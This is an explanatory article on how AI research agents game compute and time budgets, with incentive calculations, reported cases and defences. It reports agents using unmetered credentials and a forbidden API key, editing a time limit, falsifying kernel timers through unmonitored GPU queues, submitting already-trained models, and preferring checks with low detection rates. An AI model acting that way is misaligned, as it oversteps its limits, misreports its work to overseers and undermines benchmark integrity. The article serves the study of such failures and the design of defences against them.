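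Separate caps on different resources can also give an agent a reason to get more of one through another's account. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system moves resources between uses until an extra unit contributes equally in each. Take an agent whose score rises by 5 ln *x* + ln *y*, where *x* is dollars spent on GPUs and *y* is dollars spent on its language model. With a single budget of $60, it would spend $50 on GPUs and $10 on the language model, and another dollar on either would add 0.1 points. If the designer instead caps each at $30, another dollar would add 0.17 points if spent on GPUs but 0.03 if spent on the language model. The agent would then gain by getting GPU work done through its language-model account. If the language model isn't metered at all, the agent should keep using it as long as it helps even slightly.

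### What each scoring rule rewards

Scoring rules differ in whether they reward using more compute or having less of it recorded. To compare them, set *a* = 10, *b* = 5 and the cap at 10 GPU-hours, and suppose that a faulty meter records only half of the hours used. The agent can exploit this by using 20 hours, of which the meter records 10, or by using 10 hours, of which it records 5.

| Rule | 10 hours used, 10 recorded | 20 hours used, 10 recorded | 10 hours used, 5 recorded |
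| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score under the cap | 21.5 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| Points per hour | 2.15 | 2.50 | 4.30 |
| Score minus 0.5 points per hour | 16.5 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Hours to reach 21.5 points | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Under the cap, an agent benefits from the faulty meter only if it does more computing. This at least produces a better model, although it makes the comparison with other agents unfair. When the score is points per hour, halving the recorded hours doubles the score without changing the model. The agent would score lower if it did more computing instead, because the extra hours add only 3.5 points to the model.

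Scoring by points per hour also rewards falsifying the record more than a cap does. Hiding one of the ten hours raises points per hour by 11%, whereas using one unrecorded hour beyond the cap raises the capped score by about 2%.

The penalty in the third row has the same effect as the cap for an honest agent. Its score is *a* + *b* ln *C* − *λC*, which is highest at *C* = *b*/*λ*, or 10 hours when *λ* = 0.5, so the agent chooses to stop where the cap would have stopped it. But under the penalty, each hour left out of the record raises the score by half a point, starting with the first.

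Omohundro's talk describes a chess robot that is rewarded according to a count of its wins stored in its memory, and that could increase the count instead of playing. Omohundro proposed defining the goal by what should happen in the world. A benchmark designer can write "hours really used" into the rules, but the scoring program can use only the meter's reading. A compute-normalized score is calculated from that reading, while a cap only checks it against a limit, so there is less to gain from changing the reading under a cap.

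### When the incentive disappears

An agent gains nothing from extra compute if its returns are flat, as they are for the many current agents that stop with much of their budget unspent. But flat returns remove the incentive only under a cap. If *b* = 0 in the table's example, both runs under the cap score 10 however many hours the agent uses, while points per hour still doubles when half of the hours go unrecorded.

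An agent can also be short of one resource when more of another wouldn't help it. Meng and colleagues report that the RSIGym agent that went outside the recorded budget still had money, but it gained access to models that the rules barred it from using as teachers at any price.

The incentive also disappears if the agent can't reach any unmetered resource. A program that can only output legal chess moves can't break into a computer, even if that would improve its play. RSIGym tries to put research agents in a similar position. They work on machines without GPUs and buy everything else from services that check the remaining budget before executing each call. The one important exception was the agents' own language model. Meng and colleagues billed it separately, and the breach occurred there.

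Where a gap remains, the designer can still make using it a bad bet. Suppose that unrecorded compute adds *g* points, that checks detect it with probability *p*, and that a detected agent loses those points along with *F* more. Evasion pays on average if (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pF*, which means that

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *F*)

With *g* = 3.5 and *F* = 20, evasion is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below about 15%. The threshold rises with the amount of compute at stake.

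| Unrecorded hours on top of 10 | Points gained | Evasion pays if the chance of detection is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 15% |
| 30 | 6.9 | 26% |
| 90 | 11.5 | 37% |

A check that catches 20% of offenders regardless of how much they took would therefore deter an agent from using ten hours but encourage it to use ninety. However, larger amounts are often easier to notice.

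The size of the penalty can vary more than designers intend. On PostTrainBench, a flagged run gets the untrained model's score of 7.5, so an agent loses only what it had honestly gained. If evasion again adds 3.5 points, a detection rate of about 18% deters an agent that honestly scores 23.2, because it loses 15.7 points if flagged. An agent that honestly scores 10 loses only 2.5 points, so deterring it takes a rate of about 58%. The penalty is weakest when a run is going badly, and an agent that has gained nothing loses nothing if flagged. A fixed deduction would avoid this problem.

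A good average detection rate does not guarantee deterrence either. If one way around the meter has a 2% chance of detection and another has 60%, the average is 31%, about twice the 15% threshold. An agent that can tell them apart will take the first and gain about 3 points on average. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that, in training, punishing the power-seeking that developers observe could inadvertently reward an agent for seeking power discreetly or when nobody is watching closely.

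### Whether agents act on the incentive

The shadow price measures how much extra resources would raise the score, but it doesn't establish that an agent will try to acquire them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that the literature often conflates: that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals, and that the agent will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if it were possible to get away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter to Thorstad too.

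An agent will act on the incentive to acquire resources only if training or instructions have made it work toward the score and nothing else it learned outweighs this. A benchmark alone doesn't make an agent work toward the score, because the score doesn't change the agent. The agent's developers may care a great deal about their ranking, but the agent's habits come from its earlier training.

Training environments change the agent, but Drexler stresses that a reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to adjust a system, and that the resulting system need not seek reward. It may have learned to write efficient code, finish quickly or obey stated limits because those habits went along with high scores. It may equally have learned to try every credential it finds, and it can have any of these habits without calculating a shadow price.

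The theorems have a similar condition. Turner and colleagues proved theirs for optimal policies, and they note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to a wide range of imperfect decision-makers, if changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect them toward different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained agents will tend to seek power for most reward functions, but only to the extent that they actually optimize the reward they were trained on.

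When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumors to speed up the research, and gave moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as an encouraging sign that such models understand a goal as one consideration among several. But a chatbot's answer to an extreme hypothetical is weak evidence of how an agent will behave nine hours into a failing training job. Borrowing an unguarded GPU looks far less harmful than giving people cancer, and agents have broken budget rules.

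A designer can therefore use high shadow prices to identify which limits would be worth breaking, but not to predict how often agents will break them. The designer has to observe agents to learn that rate, which can change with every new model. The designer can settle in advance whether an agent that does pursue the score would gain anything by breaking a limit.

### Resources useful within and after the run

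Extra resources become less valuable as a deadline approaches. Suppose an agent has ten hours on one GPU and could find a second by searching for an hour while the first sits idle. At the start, the search is worthwhile, because nine hours on two GPUs give 18 GPU-hours instead of 10 and add 2.9 points. Searching would raise the expected score even if it succeeded only about 16% of the time. With less than two hours left, the search would lose more GPU time than the second GPU could add. An agent that pursues only the score of its current run should therefore look for extra compute early, if at all.

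Other resources, such as money, a copied password or a program that keeps running elsewhere, are still valuable after the deadline but do nothing for the current score. Drexler's argument is strongest for these resources, because an agent with no goals beyond the run would waste time acquiring them.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a similar distinction between agents that seek reward within an episode, meaning the stretch of activity that is scored in training, and agents with goals that extend beyond it. Changing the budget has little effect on the second kind of agent, because its reason to acquire resources doesn't come from the score. Flat returns, a looser cap or a loss of 20 points may not outweigh that reason. The agent might also stay well within the budget and score well if that made its developers more likely to trust it with more resources later.

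An episode can span more than one run. If developers score a series of runs together and the runs share a disk, an agent can raise the total score by saving a trained model there for the next run to use. If they score each run separately, saving the model doesn't raise the score of the run that saved it, but the next run still benefits from compute that isn't counted toward its own budget.

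## How AI agents have gamed budgets

AI agents have gamed budgets by using resources the meter didn't record, trying to raise a time limit, making a timer read too low, and submitting a model someone else had trained. Most published accounts describe a single run or give no count. Agents cheat on the score itself far more often, for example by training on the test questions, so the high cheating rates researchers have reported mostly reflect that kind of cheating rather than budget gaming.

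### Resources that the meter missed

The best-documented case is from RSIGym, where the budget didn't count the agent's use of its own language model. The agent's machine held the credentials for that model, and in one run the agent, Claude Opus 5, found them shortly after starting. It wrote scripts that used them to send requests to about 14 models and checked its balance before and after each request. The balance didn't change, which confirmed that these requests weren't charged to the budget.

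Meng and colleagues had a second AI agent monitor each run, and it reported the probes. By the time the researchers stopped that run, 15 requests had succeeded, using about 102,000 tokens worth $0.06 at list prices.

Six cents is at most about 0.01% of the budget, so the agent had gained almost nothing. But it had learned how to get text from other models without reducing its balance, which could have been worth much more. The rules allowed only one model as a source of training data, and the agent had to pay to use it. The run ended too early to show whether the agent would have trained on the other models' text.

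The loophole in PostTrainBench was an OpenAI key that some tasks supply so that a paid model can grade the answers. Rank and colleagues put a note in the evaluation script forbidding any other use of the key. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which was training a 4-billion-parameter model for creative writing, acknowledged the ban about two and a half hours into its run and switched to public datasets. Several training attempts then produced garbled text. At around hour seven, with about three hours left, the agent considered generating 200 to 500 example prompts and responses. It then ran a script that requested them from GPT-4o mini, and did not mention the ban again.

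The agent broke a ban rather than a numerical limit, but it still used compute outside its budget. The ten-hour budget covers one H100, while GPT-4o mini ran on OpenAI's machines at the benchmark's expense. Rank and colleagues found one such case. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the PostTrainBench team re-audited its leaderboard after agents had distilled from outside models (trained on a stronger model's output), so there were probably other cases later.

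Extra attempts can also go uncounted. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes agents working on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun scored by training steps instead of time. Because training is noisy, a recipe has to pass a statistical test over several runs. In earlier experiments, agents had abused the number of runs to pass it. Only the steps within a run count toward the score, so an agent can repeat a mediocre recipe until it gets a lucky set of results. Parameter Golf's organizers objected to people doing the same with random seeds.

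### A time limit that an agent tried to raise

The AI Scientist, a research agent that the company Sakana AI released in 2024, comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its developers gave each experiment two hours. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), when some experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces one of these edits, which changed the limit from two hours to four.

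In another run, the agent wrote an experiment that started a new copy of itself, and the copies multiplied until someone stopped them by hand. The paper attributes this to weak sandboxing, along with a run that filled nearly a terabyte of storage by saving the model after every training step. Sakana AI's staff elsewhere described the self-copying as a sneaky way to run code for longer, but it looks more like a bug, since runaway processes would do little to help an experiment.

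The edited time limit is harder to dismiss, but it is the only well-known case of an agent trying to change a cap directly, and the system is more than two years old. Its developers wrote that this happened "in some cases", without giving a number.

### Timers that recorded too little

Most of the false measurements come from work on kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Kernels are hard to time because the main program sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish. A timer that stops before the GPU finishes leaves out some of the running time.

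METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. The code that o3 submitted disabled the step in which the timer waits for the GPU, which falsified the measured time. It also returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed for comparison, instead of computing it, which left hardly any work to time. The kernel therefore appeared to run almost instantly.

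*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports a similar problem in a project that used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to write faster kernels. The benchmark that supplied the reward timed only the GPU's main queue of work, so the model learned to write code that put work into other queues. Some of its code also reduced the size of the problem, which did save time but left part of the task undone.

Eight months later, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, found agents exploiting the same gap by hiding work in unmonitored queues. Other agents tampered with the timing code or exploited the fact that the benchmark times the same kernel many times in a row.

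Agents have also tried to falsify the time of whole training runs. On early versions of its NanoGPT task, METR saw agents try to operate the timer themselves or report their own elapsed time. Some tried to bring in a model they had trained before the clock started. Others tried to make up the model's final accuracy, which is ordinary reward hacking because it falsifies the result, not the time. METR gives no counts for these attempts.

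Two changes that agents made in METR's final version are borderline. Claude Opus 4.8 kept training until a check first met the target, which accounted for a speed-up of about 0.55%. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once it was very close to the target, which accounted for about 0.5%. METR considers such changes a special case of reward hacking. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both as brittle, but thought that some underlying techniques, such as freezing parts of a model late in training, were quite reasonable. Neither change gamed the budget, because the timer recorded the training time correctly.

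People have also gamed time limits. METR paid its human participants more for better scores, and on rare occasions they started their clocks late. METR knows of only one participant who reward hacked in the way that models do, but notes that people had easier options. An agent has no clock to start, so it has to interfere with the software. Because of the late starts, some participants used more time than METR recorded, which makes people look slightly better in comparisons with agents.

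All the cases of agents gaming a timer come from tasks scored on the speed of a program or a training run. The agents in RSIGym, PostTrainBench and the AI Scientist worked under caps, and they tried to get more compute rather than lower the timer reading. This fits the incentives, because a lower reading directly improves a speed score but doesn't by itself improve a score under a cap. The evidence for this pattern is weak, though, because there are very few cases and people who build kernel benchmarks have more reason than most to check their timers.

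### Earlier compute passed off as new

An agent can get around a cap on training time by submitting a model that has already been trained. In PostTrainBench, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, then submitted the official instruction-tuned version, which Qwen's developers had already trained. It wrote in a script comment that every attempt had produced garbage, so "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission". In an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude also downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the one it was given.

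Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, so the submitted model had received hundreds of times more post-training compute than the agent was allowed. Submitting it would also have raised the score far more than extra hours would. The official versions average 51.1% on PostTrainBench, compared with 10.3% for Kimi K2.5, while agents given ten hours instead of one gained only several points.

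In another Claude run, the agent had a similar chance to break the rules but didn't. It noticed that the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B was good at calling functions, then reread its instructions and concluded that it had to use the base model.

Reusing old work is normal in research, and the PostTrainBench agents all start from a model that took far more compute to train than the agents use. So Li and colleagues count the use of pretrained models as legitimate in HackBench, their collection of research runs that contain reward hacks, but they count it as a hack when an agent repackages stored predictions from earlier methods as a new method. Reuse is legitimate if the rules allow the old work as a starting point and the agent doesn't present it as the result of the current run.

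### Innocent explanations

Some of these agents may not have been trying to cheat. Rank and colleagues suspect that the ban on using the key dropped out of GPT-5.1 Codex Max's working memory during the long session. The agent did follow the ban while it remembered it, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it, for example by repeating the rule every hour to see whether the violations stop.

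METR had the same difficulty with a task that allowed only a few kinds of mathematical operation. Models often used forbidden operations, sometimes getting very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten the rule or were ignoring it, so it left the task out of its results. Forgetting a limit gives an agent the same unfair advantage as ignoring it. The distinction matters more for predicting behavior, since forgetting should become more common as runs get longer and less common as models' memory improves.

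Unclear rules explain other cases. The function-calling benchmark in PostTrainBench stores its test questions in a file labeled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them by mistake. METR also saw o3 mistakenly search its machine for answers that weren't there. METR counted this as reward hacking but was unsure whether it was really cheating, since the answers didn't exist.

Whether an agent has gamed a budget can depend on what the designer wanted. HackBench treats cutting compute as legitimate if the agent still does the real task, but a designer who wanted every agent to train for the full time would disagree.

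The RSIGym case is less ambiguous. Opus 5 tried about 14 models through credentials meant for running the agent itself, when it already had a documented service for calling other models. A careful engineer might well check the balance before and after a request to find out its cost, but that doesn't explain why the agent used those credentials. Meng and colleagues call it a budget hack, which seems right, although they stopped the agent before it had used the gap to improve its score.

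The AI Scientist's edit was plausibly ordinary debugging. Raising the limit is one of the first things a programmer tries when a job times out, and the agent may have treated the two-hour limit as a setting like any other. Claude Opus 4.5 instead cut its training data when its training job timed out in PostTrainBench.

The kernels in CUDA-L1 could also have arisen without any intention to deceive. Running work in several GPU queues at once is a standard way to make programs faster. If the model produced such code by chance, the faulty timer would have rewarded it, and training would have made it more common whether or not the model understood how the timer worked.

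These explanations don't fit o3's kernel. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to fake the result matched what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. Kimi K2.5 likewise wrote that it was submitting a different model from the one it was supposed to train. Both agents were open about what they were doing, which made them easier to catch. In one PostTrainBench run, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 renamed functions in test questions it had copied, apparently to disguise where they came from.

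### How often agents game budgets

Researchers have published many rates of reward hacking, but hardly any for budget gaming alone. Several of the reward hacking rates come from two benchmarks published in August 2026. In *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026), agents try to improve the results of 48 published machine learning papers, using the papers' own code. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has three machine learning tasks with an optional shortcut planted in the data. The shortcut raises the public test score but fails on a hidden test.

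The table combines their figures with those from METR and the benchmarks discussed above. HCAST is METR's collection of mostly software tasks, and RE-Bench is METR's set of machine learning research tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent | Behavior counted | Share of runs | Includes budget gaming? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCAST | o3 | reward hacking of all kinds | 0.7% | not separately |
| RE-Bench | o3 | reward hacking of all kinds | over 30% | not separately |
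| DeltaML-Bench, 6 hours | Claude Sonnet 4 | reward hacking of all kinds | 33.3% of 192 | not separately |
| DeltaML-Bench, 12 hours | Claude Sonnet 4 | reward hacking of all kinds | 47.9% of 96 | not separately |
| DeltaML-Bench, 6 hours | GPT-5 | reward hacking of all kinds | 10.9% of 192 | not separately |
| DeltaML-Bench, 12 hours | GPT-5 | reward hacking of all kinds | 9.4% of 96 | not separately |
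| BaitBench | seven agents | using a shortcut in the data | 57.1% | no |
| PostTrainBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | training on test data | 14.3% of 84 | no |
| PostTrainBench | Kimi K2.5 | submitting an existing model | 1 of 28 | yes |
| RSIGym | all agents | using models outside the budget | 1 of 42 | yes |
| Prime Intellect's speedrun | 18 models | cheating of any kind | 0 of 153 | not separately |

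METR reports that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, which implies a rate above 30% on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run. METR suggests that this may be because agents can read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which shows them how to get around it and may prompt them to try. RE-Bench tasks are also harder and use different scaffolding.

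METR also searched for cheating differently on the two sets. On RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores, then checked every run of any task where they had found cheating. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. When METR used both methods on runs by an older Claude model, it found five cases in total, three by inspecting high scores and four with the language model. Each method missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher than the reported ones, and part of the difference between HCAST and RE-Bench could come from the different search methods.

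When the time limit in DeltaML-Bench doubled from 6 to 12 hours, Claude Sonnet 4's cheating rate rose from 33.3% to 47.9%, while GPT-5's fell slightly. Moukpe and colleagues caution that their data don't show whether the extra time caused the increase. Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of only 1.2 hours under the shorter limit and 1.6 under the longer one, so it must rarely have run short of time under either.

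DeltaML-Bench's audit flags hardcoded results, missing model files, and logs that show too little training. An agent that fails these checks has typically claimed computation it didn't do, which is in some ways the opposite of gaming a budget by using undeclared compute. An honest agent that forgot to save its model could also fail, and DeltaML-Bench did not measure how often the audit is wrong. The audit found no violations in 576 runs with a second scaffold, which searches systematically through possible solutions, but the researchers did not test which of the scaffold's features made the difference.

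Only two of the rates count budget gaming, and each is based on one incident. The RSIGym figure is correct only if the researchers excluded no other runs. With one case in 42, the underlying rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 13%. For the other PostTrainBench incident, in which an agent misused the OpenAI key, it is unclear how many runs to count when calculating a rate, because the same agent was also run in additional experiments with different time limits and reasoning settings.

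These numbers may understate how common budget gaming is, because few audits look for it. PostTrainBench's automated judge checks for test data and substituted models, but not for the use of paid services. Li and colleagues sort reward hacks into eight categories, including fabricated results and altered scoring programs. None is specific to budgets, so an agent whose only violation was using a second GPU would be hard to classify.

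Agents probably rarely game their budgets for now, because many leave much of their budget unspent and cheating with the test answers usually works better. Training on a benchmark's questions can raise an agent's score a lot in minutes, whereas secretly doubling its compute takes hours and may add only a few points.

Prime Intellect found no cheating in 153 runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, some of which lasted more than a week. At first, an independent language model audited every run hourly. After hundreds of audit reports found no cheating, the staff switched the auditor off and checked for cheating when they reviewed the results. If the runs were independent and the checks missed nothing, a cheating rate above about 2% of runs is unlikely.

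The lack of cheating may be due more to the environment than to the agents, which had much less opportunity to cheat. They had no internet access, and to claim a record they had to pass a test on eight fixed seeds that they couldn't change. Prime Intellect had added such constraints because of the abuses in its earlier runs. It is also possible that developers have made their models more honest, since these agents, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were newer than most of those in the table.

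## Enforcing the budget and auditing the result

Prime Intellect's results suggest that an environment with few loopholes can prevent most cheating. To close the loopholes in a budget, designers can take six steps: list every resource the agent can reach, remove each one or count its use against the budget, keep the meter outside the agent's workspace, block over-budget use before it happens, rerun the submission on clean hardware, and audit the records. The early steps matter most because the later ones can rarely make up for a resource nobody listed. RSIGym's design includes most of these steps, and its one known breach came through a resource its budget left out.

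### Listing what the agent can reach

The list should include anything that could raise the score, whether or not the designer expects the agent to use it. For a benchmark with one GPU and internet access, a reasonable list would be:

| Resource | How to control it | Where else its use leaves a trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The GPU | charge by the hour | hardware log |
| Other machines | block connections to them | network log |
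| The agent's own language model | charge per token | provider's bill |
| Other paid models | block, or charge per token | provider's bill |
| Models that other people trained | allow only named ones | download log |
| Files from earlier runs | start with an empty disk | copy of the disk at the start |
| Scoring attempts | cap the number | scoring server's log |

The last column is for the audit, which compares records from different systems.

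Designers should test the list by trying to reach things from inside the agent's workspace, because the documentation may be wrong. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) describes a chip-design benchmark whose rules restricted agents to the folder with the design they were improving, but the software didn't enforce this. In the transcripts of 56 runs, Bhadra found five occasions when an agent had read a public test file. The hidden tests that decide the score were elsewhere, so the harm was probably small, but Bhadra learned of the gap only after the runs ended.

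A test like this takes little time, and on RSIGym it would have revealed the credentials that Claude Opus 5 later found. It can't list every route for an agent with open internet access, because nobody knows every service such an agent could use. A stronger model may also find a route that the designer and earlier models missed.

### Removing or charging for each resource

RSIGym gives its agents five paid services instead of a GPU. These services train models, run them, supply text from frontier models, evaluate results and provide extra machines. Meng and colleagues keep the credentials for the companies behind the services and give the agent one key per run. The key carries the run's budget and permissions, so the check that enforces the budget can also block a forbidden model or keep a rented machine off the internet.

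One run had no public internet access. Early on, the agent tried to direct an evaluation job to its own model server, which would have recorded the incoming requests, but the network rules blocked it. The system the agent finally submitted succeeded 7 fewer times in 267 attempts than the starting system. In a similar run with internet access, the submitted system succeeded 5 fewer times. One run of each is too few to tell whether isolation made the research harder.

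Services like these take effort to build, and they limit what an agent can try. RSIGym's training service offers only LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, while an agent with its own GPU could use any training method. But with a service, nobody pays for a GPU to sit idle while the agent thinks.

Two changes would close the gap RSIGym left around the agent's own language model. A relay outside the machine could add the credentials to each request and accept requests for only one model, so the agent never holds a usable key. The designer could also count the agent's thinking and its experiments against the same budget.

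Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, do the second of these in AIDE², a system in which a research agent repeatedly rewrites its own code. Each new version of the agent gets a fixed number of dollars per task to cover both its tokens and the cost of running its programs, so it gains nothing by shifting work between the two. The drawback is that an agent with an expensive language model can afford fewer experiments, so its score depends partly on the model provider's prices.

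### Keeping the meter outside the workspace

A timer in the agent's own script, or a usage log the agent can write to, cannot enforce a budget because the agent can change it. RSIGym's services keep their own record of every job, including its cost and training data, so the record doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this kind of separation on the program that computes the score. It did not test budget meters, but a meter in the workspace has the same weakness. The experiments used two small open models and three machine learning tasks. The first experiments ran scripted attacks that always tried both to alter the evaluation program and to read the test data during training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with 120 runs per model in each row.

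| Protection | Altering the evaluation | Reading the test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring with a clean copy kept outside | 0% | 100% |
| Blocking test files during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one attack completely and had no effect on the other. When the models worked without a script, they tried to alter the evaluation program in half of the runs and never read the test data. Scoring with the outside copy of the program defeated every attempt. The 50% figure is a poor guide to other agents. It was the same for both models, and the researchers used two agent setups, so one setup may have edited the program in every run and the other in none.

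Scoring with the outside copy raised the median running time by about 25–31% in the unscripted runs. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%. A designer who sets a time limit should stop the clock during such checks, because an overhead of 25–31% would otherwise leave an agent with a ten-hour limit only about eight hours to work.

A timer that runs outside the workspace can still be inaccurate. For example, if it measures only one of the GPU's queues, it will miss the work in the others.

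### Refusing spending before it happens

A cap holds only if the software checks it before the agent uses more of the resource. GateTruth's software checked tokens, time and tool calls between calls to the language model, so a single long call could exceed a limit before the next check. It also let the model write as many tokens in each call as the budget had left, without reserving any for the text the model had to read. As a result, 31 of the 56 runs exceeded their token budgets, by as much as 24,652 tokens.

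The software missed one of these overruns. GPT-5 used 155,657 tokens on a task with a budget of 150,000, but the software skipped the final check because GPT-5 declared the work finished in its last call. This run was GPT-5's only success on the benchmark's eight agent tasks. A stricter check would probably have left the design unchanged, since GPT-5 did no further work in that call, but the published record wrongly showed the run as within budget. Bhadra has since fixed both faults by reserving tokens for the input and checking after every call.

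RSIGym checks the balance before every call, records the cost when the work finishes, and stops a training run if it exhausts the budget. In any system that checks first and charges later, simultaneous jobs can still exceed the budget. If an agent has $20 left and submits three $15 jobs at once, each one passes the check and the total comes to $45.

Reservations prevent this. If *B* is the budget, *S* the amount already spent and *R* the amount reserved for jobs in progress, the software accepts a new job with a maximum cost of *c* only if

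*S* + *R* + *c* ≤ *B*

The software adds *c* to *R* when the job starts. When the job ends, it subtracts *c* from *R* and adds the actual cost to *S*. In the example, it would allow the first job and refuse the other two. The drawback is that an agent with $12 left can't start a job that might cost $15, even if the job would have cost only $10.

Strict limits can also distort the results. In another part of GateTruth, models write a chip design in a single answer, and in the first round Bhadra cut off each answer at 4,096 tokens. GPT-5 returned no usable code on 22 of 60 tasks. When Bhadra raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, that number fell to zero and GPT-5 rose from fifth place to first among seven models. The limit may not explain the whole difference, because Bhadra also changed the program that extracts the code, and the providers may have updated their models between the rounds.

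Refusing calls can limit spending only if the calls pass through the service that authorizes them. Opus 5's requests to other models never reached RSIGym's authorization service, so the service could not refuse them.

### Rerunning the submission

If the agent has to submit its training program along with the trained model, the designer can rerun the program after the run, under the official limit, on a fresh machine with the original files and no internet access. The program will usually fail to reproduce the result if the agent submitted a model that someone else had trained, falsified the timer or used a second GPU. The rerun takes as much compute as the final training job, which is usually much less than the search that led to it.

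Rerunning a submission doesn't show how much compute the agent used to find its recipe, or whether the submission contains outside help, such as training examples written by a forbidden model. Scores vary between runs even when the agent followed the rules, so the designer has to decide in advance how large a shortfall to accept, and may have to rerun the program many times, as METR did on the NanoGPT speedrun.

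Reruns are possible only if the designer keeps what the agents submitted. GateTruth's software deleted the designs from all 56 agent runs after scoring them, so nobody can score them again.

Repeating a measurement on a clean machine won't expose a program that works well only under that measurement. To check for this, Srikanth and colleagues had agents make GPU kernels as fast as they could in an isolated benchmark, then inserted the kernels into programs that train a small language model or one of two image models. This gave 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program. They counted a pair as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but lost over half of its speed-up in training or crashed.

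By this definition, the agent that AIDE² started from reward-hacked on 55% of the pairs (21), and the last improved version on 32% (12). An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years did so on 39%. AIDE² did not use kernel tasks to choose between versions, so it can't have been selecting for this test. Some of the failures may not come from cheating, since a kernel can simply be fast on one size of input and slow on another. The test is still useful to someone who wants faster training, because such a kernel doesn't help them, whether or not the agent cheated.

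A designer who copies this test should time the same operation in both settings. If an operation takes 10% of the training time, a kernel that makes it twice as fast shortens training by only 5%, so the kernel would seem to fail if the timer covered the whole job.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions take almost no effort to add, but they have had weak and inconsistent effects. METR tested four instructions on a task in which o3 had to speed up a training script, with 20 runs each. Asking the model to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to reward hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 reward-hacked in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs per prompt, METR could easily have missed a reduction of 20 percentage points.

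Prasad and colleagues had enough runs to measure a smaller effect. The seven agents in BaitBench cheated in 57.1% of runs overall, with a rate of 60.2% under the ordinary prompt and 54.0% when a rule warned against such shortcuts, a reduction of about 6 points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5). Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. In a further test, agents cheated at practically the same rate whether or not they had to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it (40 of 71 runs with the requirement, 35 of 63 without).

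Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem, for example by naming the shortcut, in at least 88% of the runs where they clearly cheated, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these cases.

Threatening a model with disqualification may deter cheating better than asking it not to cheat. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* repeated METR's task and found that o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to 3 of 10. A difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time, though it comes from one task and one of several prompts that the author tried. When the author rewrote the prompt to sound like a request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating.

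By contrast, when Li and colleagues collected runs for HackBench, agents using GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rarely cheated if the instructions explicitly prohibited it. Newer models may follow such rules better, or there may have been less incentive to cheat on these tasks. None of these experiments tested a rule about budgets. A written rule is still worth including because it makes violations easier to penalize, but it shouldn't replace a control that the agent can't ignore.

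### Searching the transcript

RSIGym audits each submission in three ways. Software searches the training data for 13-word sequences that also appear in the test tasks, a second check traces the submitted model back to its origin, and a language model reviews the transcript and the submission. Every submission passed. None of these audits is designed to check spending, and a separate live monitor caught Opus 5's use of other models.

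The PostTrainBench team re-audited its published results partly because agents had learned from outside models, which the original check by Rank and colleagues did not cover. Another reason, according to Li and colleagues, was that agents had built training data around the test questions. To apply a new rule to old runs, an auditor needs their full transcripts as well as the submissions.

Hacks are hard to find in those transcripts. The 169 runs in HackBench have a median length of 264 commands and over a million characters, and the median number of commands that belong to a hack is one. Li and colleagues gave the full transcripts to eight language models and asked which commands were hacks. On average, the best model, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands in a run, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. The weakest, GLM-5.2, found 33%.

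These figures may not carry over to ordinary audits. In 128 of the 169 runs, Li and colleagues had a language model insert the hack into a real transcript and adjust the later output to match. Every run in the set also contains a hack, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on honest runs, which can outnumber correct alarms when cheating is rare. For example, if 2% of 1,000 runs contained a hack, a monitor that flagged 75% of those and 5% of the honest runs would flag 15 runs with hacks and 49 without. About three quarters of its alarms would be false.

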